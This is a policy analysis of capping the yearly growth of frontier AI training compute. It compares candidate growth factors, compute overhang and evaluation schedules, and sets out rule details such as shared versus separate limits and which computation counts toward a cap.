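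Carlsmith gives an example in which two countries might restrain themselves without any enforcement. Each country believes that the risk of human extinction is 50 percent if it builds superintelligence first, 60 percent if its rival does, and 10 percent if neither rushes. If the rival is rushing, it makes sense to rush too. If the rival is holding back, rushing adds 40 percentage points to the risk of extinction, which may well outweigh the advantage of winning. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, a game in which each player does best by cooperating as long as the others cooperate. The reasoning supports a halt as much as a cap, and it fails if one government doesn't believe in the risk. Trump's remark about exaggerated concerns suggests this is a practical problem.

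### How large would the compute overhang be?

Under a growth cap, factories can go on producing chips faster than developers may use them in the largest training runs. The unused headroom is the compute overhang. Let h be the factor by which usable chip capacity grows each year, and g the permitted growth factor. If the largest permitted run at the start is also the largest possible one, then after t years the largest possible run exceeds the largest permitted run by a factor of

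R(t) = (h/g)ᵗ

With h = 3 and g = 1.58, the headroom grows about 1.9-fold a year and reaches 6.8-fold after three years. An h of 3 is plausible because the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has recently grown about 2.5-fold a year, and that of the largest data center about 3.3-fold.

| Growth factor (g), with h = 3 | Headroom after three years | Headroom after five years |
|---|---|---|
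| 1 (fixed ceiling) | 27-fold | 243-fold |
| 1.58 | 6.8-fold | 25-fold |
| 2 | 3.4-fold | 7.6-fold |
| 3 | none | none |

If a cap of 1.58 times a year ended after three years, a developer could move straight to a run 6.8 times as large as the last permitted one. That jump is large, equal to about 14 months of growth at the trend of fivefold a year, but much smaller than the roughly 65-fold increase from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Overhang is a common objection to any slowdown, but it applies most strongly to a fixed ceiling.

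A developer released from the cap would have at most the chips it would have had anyway, so the cap itself would not make the eventual training run any larger. The world would reach the same level of compute later but more abruptly, and Carlsmith worries that this could harm a civilization that hasn't adapted to the built-up progress.

The formula can be wrong in both directions. Companies may order fewer chips if they can't use them for training, which would lower h. Developers would use the chips they do buy to serve customers and run experiments, and would have to give up some of that to start a giant training run. But those experiments may improve training methods in the meantime, and capability would then jump further than it would from compute alone.

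The headroom does no harm while the cap lasts and binds everyone. It becomes a problem if the cap ends suddenly, for example after an election or the collapse of a treaty. A regulator who can plan the ending can avoid a jump in training compute by raising g in stages. If h stayed at 3 and the regulator raised g to 5, developers would need almost four years to use up 6.8-fold headroom.

Headroom also gives developers more reason to break the rule each year. Under a cap of 1.58-fold growth per year, a secret violator could gain a 1.9-fold advantage after one year and a 6.8-fold advantage after three. A cap that is easy to accept at first may therefore need stricter enforcement later.

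If the cap leaves some developers out, how soon they catch up depends on how fast their own chip capacity grows. An outside developer that can manage only a tenth of the permitted compute but triples its capacity every year would catch up with the largest permitted run in about 2.1 years under a fixed ceiling. That would take about 3.6 years if the cap let compute grow 1.58-fold a year, or 5.7 years if it let compute double.

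### Does a cap only postpone the danger?

A cap set at any yearly growth factor above 1 eventually permits a training run of any size. A run 100 times as large as today's is 2.9 years away if compute grows fivefold a year, 6.6 years away if it doubles, and 10 years away if it grows by a factor of 1.58. If models of that size are dangerous and nobody has learned to make them safe by then, the cap will only have delayed the harm.

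In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Häggström (2026) compares frontier AI development to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon. He first wrote that Amodei was proposing to slow to about 50 km/h, but changed that to 85 after reading the second essay. He thinks the driver must stop the car in either case.

The comparison is fair if the fog never lifts. If researchers are getting better at recognizing dangerous abilities, however, a slower driver has a better chance of seeing the edge in time to brake. That is the reason to pair a growth cap with a stopping condition. Each year the permitted run would grow by the factor g if the condition held, and otherwise stay the same size:

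C(t + 1) = g · C(t) if the condition holds, and C(t) if it doesn't

Leicht similarly favors combining limits on inputs, such as compute, with safety standards that developers must meet before going further. Amodei says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely, but this is one company's promise, with no stated test for when it applies.

Compute limits are attractive partly because a regulator can enforce them without deciding which models are dangerous. A stopping condition requires that decision. Lifland thinks disputed judgment calls are unavoidable given the current science of risk assessment, and he has more faith in limits on research compute than in blocking models until their safety catches up. If growth continues until testers find a danger, a single missed warning allows the next increase. Requiring developers to prove their models safe before growth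 resumes could instead turn the cap into a fixed ceiling for years, and the overhang would then grow at the full rate of h.

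## What could the yearly growth factor be based on?

OpenAI never gave a number for its suggested growth cap, so anyone who wants one has to base the number on something else. The plausible sources give growth factors between about 1.3 and 2.6 a year. After five years, the largest training run permitted under the loosest of these caps would be more than thirty times the size of the largest permitted under the strictest.

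### The 0.2 OOMs/year target

The most explicit proposal is *The 0.2 OOMs/year target*, which appeared on the forum LessWrong in spring 2023. It proposes that all nations, organizations and individuals keep the growth of machine learning training runs below 0.2 orders of magnitude a year from 2020 until 2050. That limit is 58 percent a year, or a hundredfold every decade. The author took the figure from Jaime Sevilla, the director of Epoch AI.

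The target is modeled on the 2°C limit in the Paris climate agreement. The author thinks that limit gave governments and campaigners one measurable goal and a common idea of success, even though they disagreed about how to get there. The author therefore offers no policy for reaching 0.2 and no official justification for it, so that people with different policies and reasons can support the same number.

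The dates and amounts are precise, however. The starting point is 10²⁴ FLOP, roughly where the trend in large runs stood in 2022, and the limit for year Y is

log₁₀ C(Y) = 24 + 0.2 × (Y − 2022)

This gives 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for 2026, 10²⁵ for 2027 and 4 × 10²⁹ for 2050. The author deliberately put the starting date in the past, because if the count began on the day of an agreement, anyone who wanted a looser limit would gain by prolonging the negotiations. The drawback is that GPT-4 had already exceeded the limit. The author estimated its training compute at 2.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which the formula would not permit until March 2029. On the same schedule, OpenAI could not have trained GPT-6 Astra until about 2037.

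The post contains some reasons for choosing 0.2, although the author declines to justify the number. Training runs grew at about that rate before AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network that set off the deep learning boom. It is also a little faster than the rate at which hardware improves. Under Moore's law, the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, or grows 1.41-fold a year. The author also argues that faster growth would bring little benefit, because an economy needs five to ten years to adapt to a shock the size of ChatGPT.

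Of these reasons, only the historical rate directly concerns training runs, but it's weak support for a safety rule. It comes from the period before 2012, when few people spent much money on training and no model was capable enough to be dangerous, so nobody needed a cap.

One commenter on the post wanted the limit to be "slightly faster than Moore's law". The commenter reasoned that machine learning is moving from a small share of the world's computing to a large one, and that training compute grows faster than computing in general during this shift but at about the same rate before and after it. A cap at exactly the general rate would stop the shift partway and leave a constant compute overhang for someone to exploit, while a cap slightly above it would slowly close the gap. Another participant pointed out that doubling every 18 months is already slightly faster than Moore's law, and the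 commenter agreed.

Others objected to the starting point. They argued that if the limit began below GPT-4, every developer that had not already built a model of that size would have to accept second-class status until 2029, and few would sign. The author replied that nuclear non-proliferation worked even though it let the existing nuclear powers keep their weapons. A commenter answered that those powers could threaten embargo or invasion, whereas GPT-4 gave OpenAI no such means of enforcement. The original schedule is now out of the question because its limit for 2027 is a hundredth of the compute GPT-6 Astra used, but a regulator could still apply the rate of 1.58 from today's largest run.

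One participant raised a more basic objection to the climate analogy, noting that climate targets don't include a fixed temperature increase per decade. This participant would have preferred a halt until researchers had made measurable progress in understanding AI. The 2°C limit applies to total warming, which is closely tied to the harm people want to avoid, whereas the 0.2 target limits only the growth rate of training compute and allows it to rise a hundredfold every ten years.

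How strict the cap is also depends on what it measures. The post suggests using each model's "effective training footprint", which is its training compute multiplied by the gain from any major improvement in method, but leaves the final choice open. If methods improve threefold a year, as recent estimates suggest, and all of that gain counts, then actual training compute would have to shrink by almost half every year to keep the footprint's growth to 1.58-fold. The 0.2 figure is far more lenient as a cap on training compute alone, which is how people usually quote it.

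### Chip performance per dollar

The yearly growth factor could be based on improvements in computing performance per dollar, since developers pay for operations rather than for the transistors that Moore's law describes. For each quarter from 2023 to 2025, Epoch AI added up the computing performance of the AI chips sold, covering 24 types, and divided it by what buyers paid in constant 2025 dollars. Performance per dollar rose by 49 percent a year, with a 90 percent interval of 36 to 66 percent. Nvidia's GB300, which came out in 2025, delivers about 37 times as much performance per dollar as the company's P100 did at its launch in 2016, which also works out to about 49 percent a year.

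A cap of 1.49 would roughly freeze the budget for the largest training run. A developer could spend the same amount each year, after inflation, and train larger models only as chips improved. This gives the cap a clear purpose, since rising budgets account for most of the past growth in training compute. A cap of 1.49 is also close to the 0.2 target, which lies within the 90 percent interval.

The growth rate has varied widely around this average. Performance per dollar rose by only 6 percent a year until the middle of 2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. A cap reset every year from the latest data would have allowed almost no growth in one year and a doubling soon afterwards. A cap based on a long-run average would be steadier, but the uncertainty in that average compounds. After five years, the low end of Epoch AI's interval would permit runs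 4.7 times as large as today's, and the high end would permit runs 12.6 times as large.

The figure can also change without any chip improving. Nvidia's prices include a large profit margin, while Epoch AI counts Google's and Amazon's chips at roughly what they pay to have them made. Partly for that reason, Google's TPU v6e delivers about two and a half times as much performance per dollar as Nvidia's GB300. If buyers shifted spending from Nvidia's chips to Google's, the average would jump. Such a shift is plausible, since Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that Broadcom, Google's manufacturing partner, doubled the computing power of its TPU shipments between the second and third quarters of 2026.

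Regulators could deal with most of this by choosing a fixed set of chips and prices. A harder problem is that chip prices have no direct connection to danger. The LessWrong commenter who favored Moore's law conceded that it might not hold once strong AI systems help design and manufacture chips. A cap tied to hardware progress would then loosen just as AI became more powerful.

### The world's stock of AI chips

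A cap could instead grow at the same rate as the world's total AI computing power, so that no new compute overhang would build up.

Estimates of this growth have fallen. In January 2026 Epoch AI fitted a trend to quarterly chip sales since 2022 and found growth of 3.3 times a year, with a 90 percent interval of 2.7 to 4.1. That period includes 2023, when the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4 was followed by a surge in which quarterly additions grew about sixfold a year. The newer figure of 2.5 times a year excludes that surge because it uses data only from 2024 onward. Epoch AI sees hints of a further slowdown, but they aren't statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

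Those figures are for new sales. The total stock roughly tripled in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). The most recent estimate, from November 2026, puts the growth in computing capacity at 2.6-fold a year, so a regulator who started from the newest measurement would choose 2.6. Kumar and Manning used an older forecast of 2.25, which its author reached by multiplying 1.35-fold growth in the number of chips by a 1.65-fold gain in their efficiency.

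The difference between this figure and 1.49 comes mostly from rising spending. The largest cloud companies have been raising their capital spending by about 70 percent a year, and a 1.7-fold rise in spending multiplied by a 1.49-fold gain per dollar gives a growth factor of about 2.5. Under a cap tied to the stock, companies would therefore have some control over their own limit, because building more data centers this year would allow them a larger training run next year.

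A cap of 2.6 might also add little to the limits that chip supply would impose anyway. At the end of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic together used perhaps 15 to 20 percent of the world's operating AI compute. OpenAI's compute had been growing about fourfold a year, faster than the world's. If the two companies quadrupled their compute every year while the world tripled its own, their combined share would double in two and a half years and reach about 80 percent within five. After that, they could grow only slightly faster than the world's total. To keep quadrupling, they would need world spending on AI chips and data centers to more than double every year, from a starting point that Epoch AI expects to be around $1 trillion.

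Individual training runs could grow faster than the total stock of compute for longer by using a rising share of it, and a cap of 2.6x a year would prevent that. The cap's main effect, though, would be to start a slowdown a few years before economic limits probably would.

### A fraction of the past trend

The simplest option is to halve the current growth rate, which is easy to explain and requires no theory of what makes a model dangerous. But half of fivefold yearly growth can mean several things. Halving the factor itself gives 2.5. Halving the yearly increase, from 400 percent to 200 percent, gives 3. Halving the growth in orders of magnitude gives the square root of 5, or about 2.24. After five years, these three caps would permit training runs about 98, 243 and 56 times as large as today's.

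Only the square root of the past growth factor gives half speed in the ordinary sense, where any given increase takes twice as long. If the past trend is fivefold a year, the cap is 2.24, and a tenfold increase takes 2.9 years instead of 1.4. If the trend is fourfold, the cap is a yearly doubling. The target of 0.2 orders of magnitude a year is stricter, at less than a third of the speed of the fivefold trend. The post that proposed it treats it as 40 percent of the trend's speed, because it puts the trend at 0.5 orders of magnitude a year.

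As that discrepancy suggests, the main weakness is that people disagree about the trend. CNAS's *Future-Proofing Frontier AI Regulation* (2024), from a Washington think tank, estimated that compute for the largest models was doubling about every seven months, or growing 3.3-fold a year. On that estimate, a cap set at half speed would be 1.8. The choice of years also matters, because the few public estimates after 2025 suggest that growth has slowed. If developers are now tripling their largest runs each year, a cap of 2.24 would let them continue at nearly three quarters of their present speed, and if they are only doubling them, the cap would not slow them.

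Once a cap was in force, the regulator could also no longer use the trend as a reference, because nobody could observe how fast training compute would have grown without the cap. Developers did not choose the original growth rate with safety in mind, so there is no reason to think that half that rate is safe.

### How much evaluators can test in a year

Basing the yearly growth factor on the work of people who test models for dangerous abilities would link it better to safety. If smaller steps in compute are useful because these evaluators can examine each one, the factor should depend on how large a step they can assess and how long that takes. Anthropic's safety rules once included a compute step of this kind.

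Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* quotes the policy's rule that Anthropic had to evaluate its models after every fourfold increase in effective compute, even during a training run, and also every three months. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the efficiency gain from better methods. A developer could therefore reach the fourfold step by using four times the compute, making its methods four times as efficient, or doubling both.

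In October 2024 Anthropic kept the fourfold step but extended the interval to six months. It had found that testing every three months made teams put frequency ahead of thoroughness and better methods. Anthropic (2026) reports in its log of policy changes that one round of tests finished three days late and that some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. The old policy had also called for a sixfold "scaling buffer", a safety margin between the models under test and more dangerous ones. Anthropic admitted that it could not predict such a margin with confidence using its techniques, and relied on observation and rough predictions.

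The fourfold step no longer applies. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February, and under the current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) it publishes a report on its models' risks every three to six months and a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model. Under its *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI tests models before deployment and sorts them into tiers by what they can do, such as whether they can attack well-defended computer systems without human help. A scheduled date, a planned release or a new ability now triggers testing at both companies.

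The abandoned step still gives a rough idea of how much change Anthropic thought its evaluators should let pass between tests. Converting it into a growth factor for training compute means dividing out the contribution of better methods. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) collects estimates of that contribution from Epoch AI, Dario Amodei, and Gundlach and colleagues, which range from about 2.8-fold to 4-fold a year. If it is threefold, evaluators who can assess one fourfold step a year could keep up with training compute that grows 1.33-fold (4/3) a year.

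If they can assess a fourfold step every six months, the rule allows effective compute to grow 16-fold in a year and training compute 5.3-fold, which is more than the past trend. So the same rule could either severely limit growth or not limit it at all, depending on how long a proper assessment takes. The best evidence on that is one company's experience that three months was too short. Anthropic now asks outside reviewers of its risk reports to comment within 30 days, but that deadline doesn't show how long a thorough review takes.

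Testing time isn't fixed either. Governments could hire more evaluators, and AI systems could do some of the work. The workload also depends on how many models developers release and how often they change them in post-training, and the size of the largest training run doesn't determine either number. These are reasons to attach a stopping condition to the cap instead of basing the yearly factor on a guess at the evaluators' average speed.

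### A target for capability growth

Most people who want to slow AI care about what models can do, and compute is only a way to control that. A regulator could choose an acceptable pace of capability growth and work back to the compute growth that would produce it.

The growth factor could be based on a target rate of capability progress, measured with Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Epoch AI reports that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning training. A regulator might aim for 7 points a year, half the recent rate.

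A footnote in Anthropic's current policy gives a way to convert a rate of AI progress into yearly growth in effective compute. Anthropic treats a doubling in the rate of progress as a warning sign, and defines it as two years' worth of normal progress in one. In its example, developers normally triple both their compute and the efficiency of their methods each year, so effective compute grows ninefold. Two years' progress in one would then require effective compute to grow 81-fold in a year.

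The same arithmetic can be used in reverse to find the cap that would produce a chosen rate of progress. Halving the normal rate would mean limiting effective compute to threefold growth a year. Better methods already provide that much, so training compute could not grow at all. Starting from the fivefold trend in training compute gives a slightly looser cap. Effective compute then grows 15-fold in a normal year and 3.9-fold in a half-speed year, so training compute could grow 1.29-fold. The calculation assumes that capability rises steadily with the logarithm of effective compute and that a cap doesn't change how fast methods improve.

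This figure comes closest to what most supporters want from a cap, and it is among the strictest. It also depends heavily on how fast methods improve. If they improve fourfold a year, as Amodei guessed in 2025, the factor falls from 1.29 to 1.12. New kinds of methods can make it invalid. Reasoning models more than doubled the yearly rise in Epoch AI's index, while public estimates show no matching acceleration in training compute. On the same assumptions, a regulator would have to limit growth in the largest training run to about 6 percent a year to bring the index's rise back down from 14 points a year to 6.

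One commenter in the LessWrong discussion suggested limiting the yearly rise in the average score across a basket of leading benchmarks, which would capture gains from better methods as well as from compute. The person who proposed the 0.2 target compared this to the basket of goods economists use to measure inflation, and guessed that the best rule would limit training compute directly but adjust the limit according to the basket's scores. The commenter later noted that developers could move into kinds of problems the basket didn't cover, so someone would have to add each new kind, using existing general models' performance as the starting point.

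Adjusting the growth factor afterwards is more promising than calculating the right one in advance. The regulator could start with a factor of 1.3 or 2, watch how fast the scores rose, and correct it the next year. But it would be reacting to models that already existed, and a developer that expected the correction might hold back its best results.

### The pace of safety research, or of society

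The most direct approach would be to estimate how much time researchers need to make AI safe, or society needs to adapt, and set the cap to allow that much time. Nobody appears to have derived a growth factor this way, and the calculation, though short, requires two numbers that no one has.

Amodei hopes for an extra year or two of safety research. The growth factor that would provide this time depends on which model the research should come before. If serious danger begins with a training run 100 times as large as today's, fivefold yearly growth would reach it in 2.9 years. Delaying that run by one year would require a growth factor of about 3.3, and delaying it by two years would require about 2.6. Lifland thinks researchers need many years, and a ten-year delay would require a factor of about 1.4. If danger begins at only ten times today's compute, even a two-year delay would require a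 factor of just under 2. Nobody knows at what size the danger begins, or how many years of research would be enough.

Safety research also has no equivalent of Epoch AI's index. Researchers can count papers or measure particular failures, but they have no accepted scale for how much of alignment is solved or how quickly it is advancing. Without one, a regulator can't calculate how fast capability can grow before safety falls behind.

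The growth factor could be based on how quickly society adapts. The LessWrong post says an economy needs five to ten years to absorb a shock like ChatGPT. If such a shock corresponds to the roughly 65-fold increase in compute from GPT-3 to GPT-4, spreading each one over five to ten years implies a yearly growth factor between 1.5 and 2.3. But the post gives no evidence for the five to ten years, and the choice of GPT-3 and GPT-4 is arbitrary. Schools, courts and hospitals will also adapt at different speeds.

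Anthropic tried to tie its pace to safety without using a number. In its 2023 policy, it committed to pausing whenever its ability to scale exceeded its ability to follow its safety procedures. Scaling meant both more compute and better algorithms, so the commitment covered more than a cap on compute would. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) was still a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

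Anthropic narrowed that commitment in the February 2026 rewrite. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by an AI governance research center, calls the new version a substantial change. Anthropic now separates what it will do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says it can't promise to follow the industry-wide recommendations alone. It argues that if a careful developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Anthropic still promises to delay a highly capable model if it has a significant lead and can't yet make a strong case that the model is safe. Its reasoning supports a rule that binds every developer, but doesn't help in choosing the growth factor.

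### How the candidates compare

Only the two hardware figures are based mainly on measurement. The half-speed figure combines a measured trend with a fraction that someone has to choose. The testing and capability figures use some measurements, but each also depends on a judgment about how much change is acceptable in a year and an uncertain estimate of how fast methods improve. The 0.2 target is a judgment with a historical precedent. It is close to the growth of chip performance per dollar, but neither number came from a study of risk, so the similarity offers limited reassurance.

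More data would narrow these ranges, but the choice of figure would still depend on the purpose of the cap. A government that mainly wants to end the spending race can defend a factor of about 1.5 with good evidence. One that worries most about compute overhang should choose a factor near 2.6 and accept that the cap will slow developers very little. One that wants to halve the growth of capability would need a factor of about 1.3, and would have to be ready to revise it whenever methods improved faster or slower than expected.

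The table applies each factor for five years to a starting run of 10²⁷ FLOP, about the size of GPT-6 Astra.

| Base | Growth factor per year | Largest permitted run after five years | What the factor rests on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the present pace of capability growth | 1.29 | 3.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP | Judgment, with an uncertain conversion |
| One fourfold step in effective compute tested each year | 1.33 | 4.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP | Judgment, from a rule Anthropic has dropped |
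| Chip performance per dollar | 1.49 | 7.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP | Measurement |
| 0.2 OOMs a year | 1.58 | 1.0 × 10²⁸ FLOP | Judgment, with a historical precedent |
| Half the speed of the fivefold trend | 2.24 | 5.6 × 10²⁸ FLOP | Measured trend, chosen fraction |
| World stock of AI chips | 2.6 | 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP | Measurement |
| Safety research or social adaptation | No established figure | Unknown | Judgment |
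| No cap, if the fivefold trend continued | 5 | 3.1 × 10³⁰ FLOP | Measured trend |

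## What must the rule specify besides the number?

Two caps with the same growth factor can permit very different training runs. Suppose the factor is 2, and a developer's largest run uses 10 units of compute one year and only 4 the next. The year after, its limit could be 8 units if the rule doubles the previous year's run, 20 if it doubles the developer's largest run to date, or 40 if the limit doubles every year regardless of use. Drafters also have to decide where the growth starts, whose runs the limit applies to, and which computation counts as training.

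### The starting amount

The starting amount C₀ multiplies every later limit. If compute may double each year, doubling C₀ allows each later level of compute a year earlier.

The rule must also specify a base date. If a government announces that C₀ will be the compute used in the largest run finished by the end of next year, developers have a reason to finish the biggest run they can before then. A date in the past, like the one in the 0.2 OOMs/year target, removes that incentive but leaves some existing models over the limit. If the limit started at GPT-4's training compute in March 2023 and doubled each year, it would not reach GPT-6 Astra's until about November 2028. Regulators would have to decide whether OpenAI could keep using the model until then.

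### Separate limits or a shared one

A cap can let each developer grow from its own largest run, or it can set the same limit on run size for every developer. Suppose the largest runs of developers A, B and C used 10, 5 and 1 units, and the cap sets an annual growth factor of 2. With separate limits, each developer may double its own largest run every year. With a shared limit, each may train a run of up to 20 units in the first year, 40 in the second and 80 in the third. The table assumes that B and C can afford to grow fivefold a year, the uncapped trend, until they reach the shared limit.

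| Year | Separate limits (A, B, C) | Shared limit | Largest runs under the shared limit (A, B, C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10, 5, 1 | 10 | 10, 5, 1 |
| 1 | 20, 10, 2 | 20 | 20, 20, 5 |
| 2 | 40, 20, 4 | 40 | 40, 40, 25 |
| 3 | 80, 40, 8 | 80 | 80, 80, 80 |

Both versions limit the largest run to 80 units in year three. With separate limits, only A reaches 80 units, and its largest run stays ten times the size of C's permanently. With a shared limit, all three reach 80 units, so their largest runs total 240 units instead of 128. The shared limit also lets B quadruple its largest run in the first year, even though the growth factor is 2.

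A shared limit is enough if the aim is to slow the growth of the world's largest model. Separate limits also give each developer's safety staff more time with each generation of models before the next, which Carlsmith thinks they need.

Separate limits take much more administration, however. The regulator needs an audited starting figure for every developer. A limit set as a multiple of a company's largest past run would be zero for a new company, so the rule needs a minimum allowance for newcomers. The regulator also has to decide what happens to limits when companies split or merge, because a small developer might buy a larger one mainly for its limit. With a shared limit, only developers close to it need to keep detailed records.

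Neither version limits the number of large runs. In year one, A could train five models of 20 units each. To prevent that, the rule would have to cap each developer's total training compute, which is one way to read OpenAI's sentence from February 2023.

### When the limit rises

If the limit rises every January, A can train a 20-unit model in December of year one and a 40-unit model a month later. Its largest run can grow fourfold in the 13 months from December of year zero to January of year two.

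A rolling twelve-month rule avoids the January jump, but it must compare a new run with the largest one that existed a year earlier. If the limit were instead twice the largest run of the past twelve months, each run would raise the limit for the next, and A could train 20 units in January, 40 in May and 80 in September. A published schedule that raises the limit every day is simpler. For a yearly doubling, the daily increase is 0.19 percent.

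The rule also needs to say which day of a training run counts. If the limit doubles every year, it rises by 68 percent during a nine-month run, so a developer could use that much more compute if the rule counted the finish date instead of the start date. The start date is easier to enforce because the regulator can check the plan before training begins. Neither date is clear if a developer keeps training the same model in stages. In a study for the European Commission, *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act*, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) warn that such methods make a separate "training run" increasingly hard to define.

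### Years without a large run

A developer may have good reasons to train a smaller model for a year, as OpenAI probably did with GPT-5. In the example of the developer that trains a 10-unit model and then a 4-unit model, the limit for the following year could be

- 8 units, if it is twice the previous year's largest run
- 20 units, if it is twice the developer's largest run to date
- 40 units, if it follows a fixed schedule from the base year, so that unused growth carries over.

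The 8-unit version would work badly because a developer that learned to train good models with less compute would lose most of its limit. It would therefore have a reason to train a huge model every year whether it needed one or not. The 20-unit version weakens that incentive. The fixed schedule removes it but allows a fourfold jump from one large model to the next.

A compromise is to let only one year of unused growth carry over. If M is the developer's largest run to date, its limit in year t is the smaller of two amounts:

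C(t) = min(C₀ · gᵗ, g² · M)

If the developer trained nothing larger in year two either, its limit in year three would be 40 units instead of 80.

A shared limit has the same problem when nobody trains a larger model. If the limit depends on actual runs, A's decision to wait also holds back B and C, and one wasteful run by A raises the limit for everyone. A fixed schedule avoids both problems.

### Which computation counts

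Models increasingly learn from other models. A developer can train one model on material written by another, known as synthetic data, or use distillation, in which a smaller "student" model learns to imitate a larger "teacher". Developers also train many versions that they discard. All of this takes compute, and existing counting rules differ on how much of it to count toward the finished model.

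In 2024, Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pre-training compute, the narrowest option, for three reasons. Scaling laws relate a model's performance to its pre-training compute. Fine-tuning usually added only about 1 percent to that compute, and the most they knew of was 14 percent, apart from one small robotics model. Developers also fine-tune the same model so often that measuring every version would be a heavy burden.

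Post-training has grown so quickly that its share of training compute is no longer small enough to ignore. Erben and colleagues estimate that it used about 20 percent of the compute for R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. A cap on pre-training alone would leave the fastest-growing part of training unlimited.

The rule also has to count the compute a model uses to generate attempts during reinforcement learning. AlphaGo Zero, which learned from simulated games, is an extreme case. Erben and colleagues estimate that generating each move took about 540 times as much compute as training on it, so a rule that counted only the training step would have missed nearly all of the compute.

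The European Commission's (2025) guidelines for developers of general-purpose models take a middle position on which compute to count towards the AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. Developers should generally count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities, including post-training and the generation of private synthetic data. If a model writes 100 samples and the developer trains on the best 10, the compute for all 100 counts. The compute used to generate public synthetic data doesn't count, because developers may be unable to tell that data from other public data. The guidelines also exclude failed experiments, safety tests, the training of a distillation teacher, and the training of reward models, which grade another model's answers during reinforcement learning.

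Erben and colleagues would not count the compute used to generate synthetic data that a developer could reuse for other models. They argue that a company that generates such data itself should not have a higher compute count than one that gets it from someone else. This exclusion is fair to developers, but it would leave a potentially large use of compute outside a cap. According to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, generating the synthetic data for Phi-4, a language model known for relying unusually heavily on such data, took about a quarter as much compute as pre-training.

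Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute proposes a much broader count in the *Appendixes* to *Keep the Future Human*. He counts every computation that could have changed the model's output if its result had been different, including data preparation, fine-tuning and the training of any teacher model. If the teacher model learned from an older model, the older model's training counts too, and so on back to the point where a person significantly changed the material. Discarded trials don't count if people chose which ones to discard. By the same logic, they would count if an AI system chose, and AI systems now do a growing share of this research.

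A hypothetical example shows how these definitions affect a growth cap. A developer trains one model in year one and another in year two, both partly on synthetic data generated by the same older, larger model.

| Computation | Year one | Year two | Heim and Koessler | European Commission | Aguirre |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 100 | 100 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Post-training | 40 | 200 | No | Yes | Yes |
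| Generating private synthetic data | 25 | 50 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Training the teacher | 200 | 200 | No | No | Yes |
| Runs that staff discarded | 30 | 60 | No | No | No |
| Total counted | | | 100, then 100 | 165, then 350 | 365, then 550 |
| Growth factor | | | 1.0 | 2.1 | 1.5 |

If compute may only double each year, the second model breaks the cap under the EU's count but not under the other two. Aguirre's count is the broadest but not the strictest here, because it includes the teacher's 200 units, which didn't change and so lower the total's growth rate. Counting more computation always makes a fixed ceiling stricter, but a growth cap is lenient if its definition of compute leaves out parts that grow faster than the parts it includes.

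Aguirre designed his method for a fixed ceiling of 10²⁷ FLOP. Under this method, if each year's model learns from the output of the previous year's, its total includes all the earlier model's compute. If a growth cap allows yearly doubling, that compute uses up half of the new model's allowance before training starts, and with a growth factor of 1.3 it uses up about 77 percent. The regulator would also have to count the compute of the earlier models that contributed to the base-year model, or developers would face a sudden shortage of allowance in the first year.

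The EU doesn't count the compute used to train a teacher model toward the student model's total. This omission is less serious under a cap than it looks, because the teacher's own training run must also stay within the limit. But a developer can still use two full-sized training runs to make one product.

### Merged models and later fine-tuning

Developers can also combine models they have already trained. If a developer combines ten models of 10²⁵ FLOP each into one, the Commission's rule adds up their compute, for a total of 10²⁶ FLOP. Erben and colleagues would count only the largest of the ten, though they accept that developers could use this to hide compute. Adding up the compute is safer for a growth cap, since a developer could otherwise combine ten permitted runs into one model with ten times the permitted compute.

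The rule must specify whether later fine-tuning counts toward a model's total. Aguirre includes it, while Heim and Koessler leave it out. The AI Act's explanation of training compute refers to methods used before deployment, and the Commission sets separate thresholds for outside developers who modify a model. The *Issue Brief* from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, recommends that a developer report only the best variant of each base model every six months.

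Reporting every six months would be too infrequent for a growth cap. The rule must also say whether updates to a released model count toward the cap. If they don't, a developer can release a model at the limit and keep training it. Counting them may force a developer at the limit to wait before correcting a fault in a released model, though the wait would usually be short. If the cap rises daily and doubles in a year, it would allow an update using 1 percent of the original run's compute after about five days.

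### Precision and paperwork

Heim and Koessler's count takes the least work, because a developer calculates it once and never has to revise it. The EU's count requires records of each training stage and of all the private synthetic data a model generated, including data the developer discarded. Mistakes can be expensive, because since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

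Aguirre's count also requires records from other companies. UltraFeedback, a dataset that developers use in post-training, contains answers from 17 models, and the makers of many of them have not disclosed their training compute. Text from the public web now includes the output of many other models. Aguirre expects regulators to use approximations, but two developers could estimate the missing figures in good faith and reach very different totals.

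Existing counting rules also tolerate errors that would be large under a growth cap. Heim and Koessler call the exact method of measurement "not critical" because compute grows fourfold a year. That reasoning works for a threshold, but a cap might allow growth of only 30 percent a year. For each tolerance, the table shows how long a developer would normally have to wait for that much extra compute.

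| Source of error | Size | Growth factor of 1.3 | Growth factor of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approximations accepted by the Frontier Model Forum | 5 percent | 2.2 months | 0.8 months |
| Minor operations that Erben and colleagues would not track in detail | 20 percent | 8.3 months | 3.2 months |
| Margin allowed by the European Commission | 30 percent | 12 months | 4.5 months |
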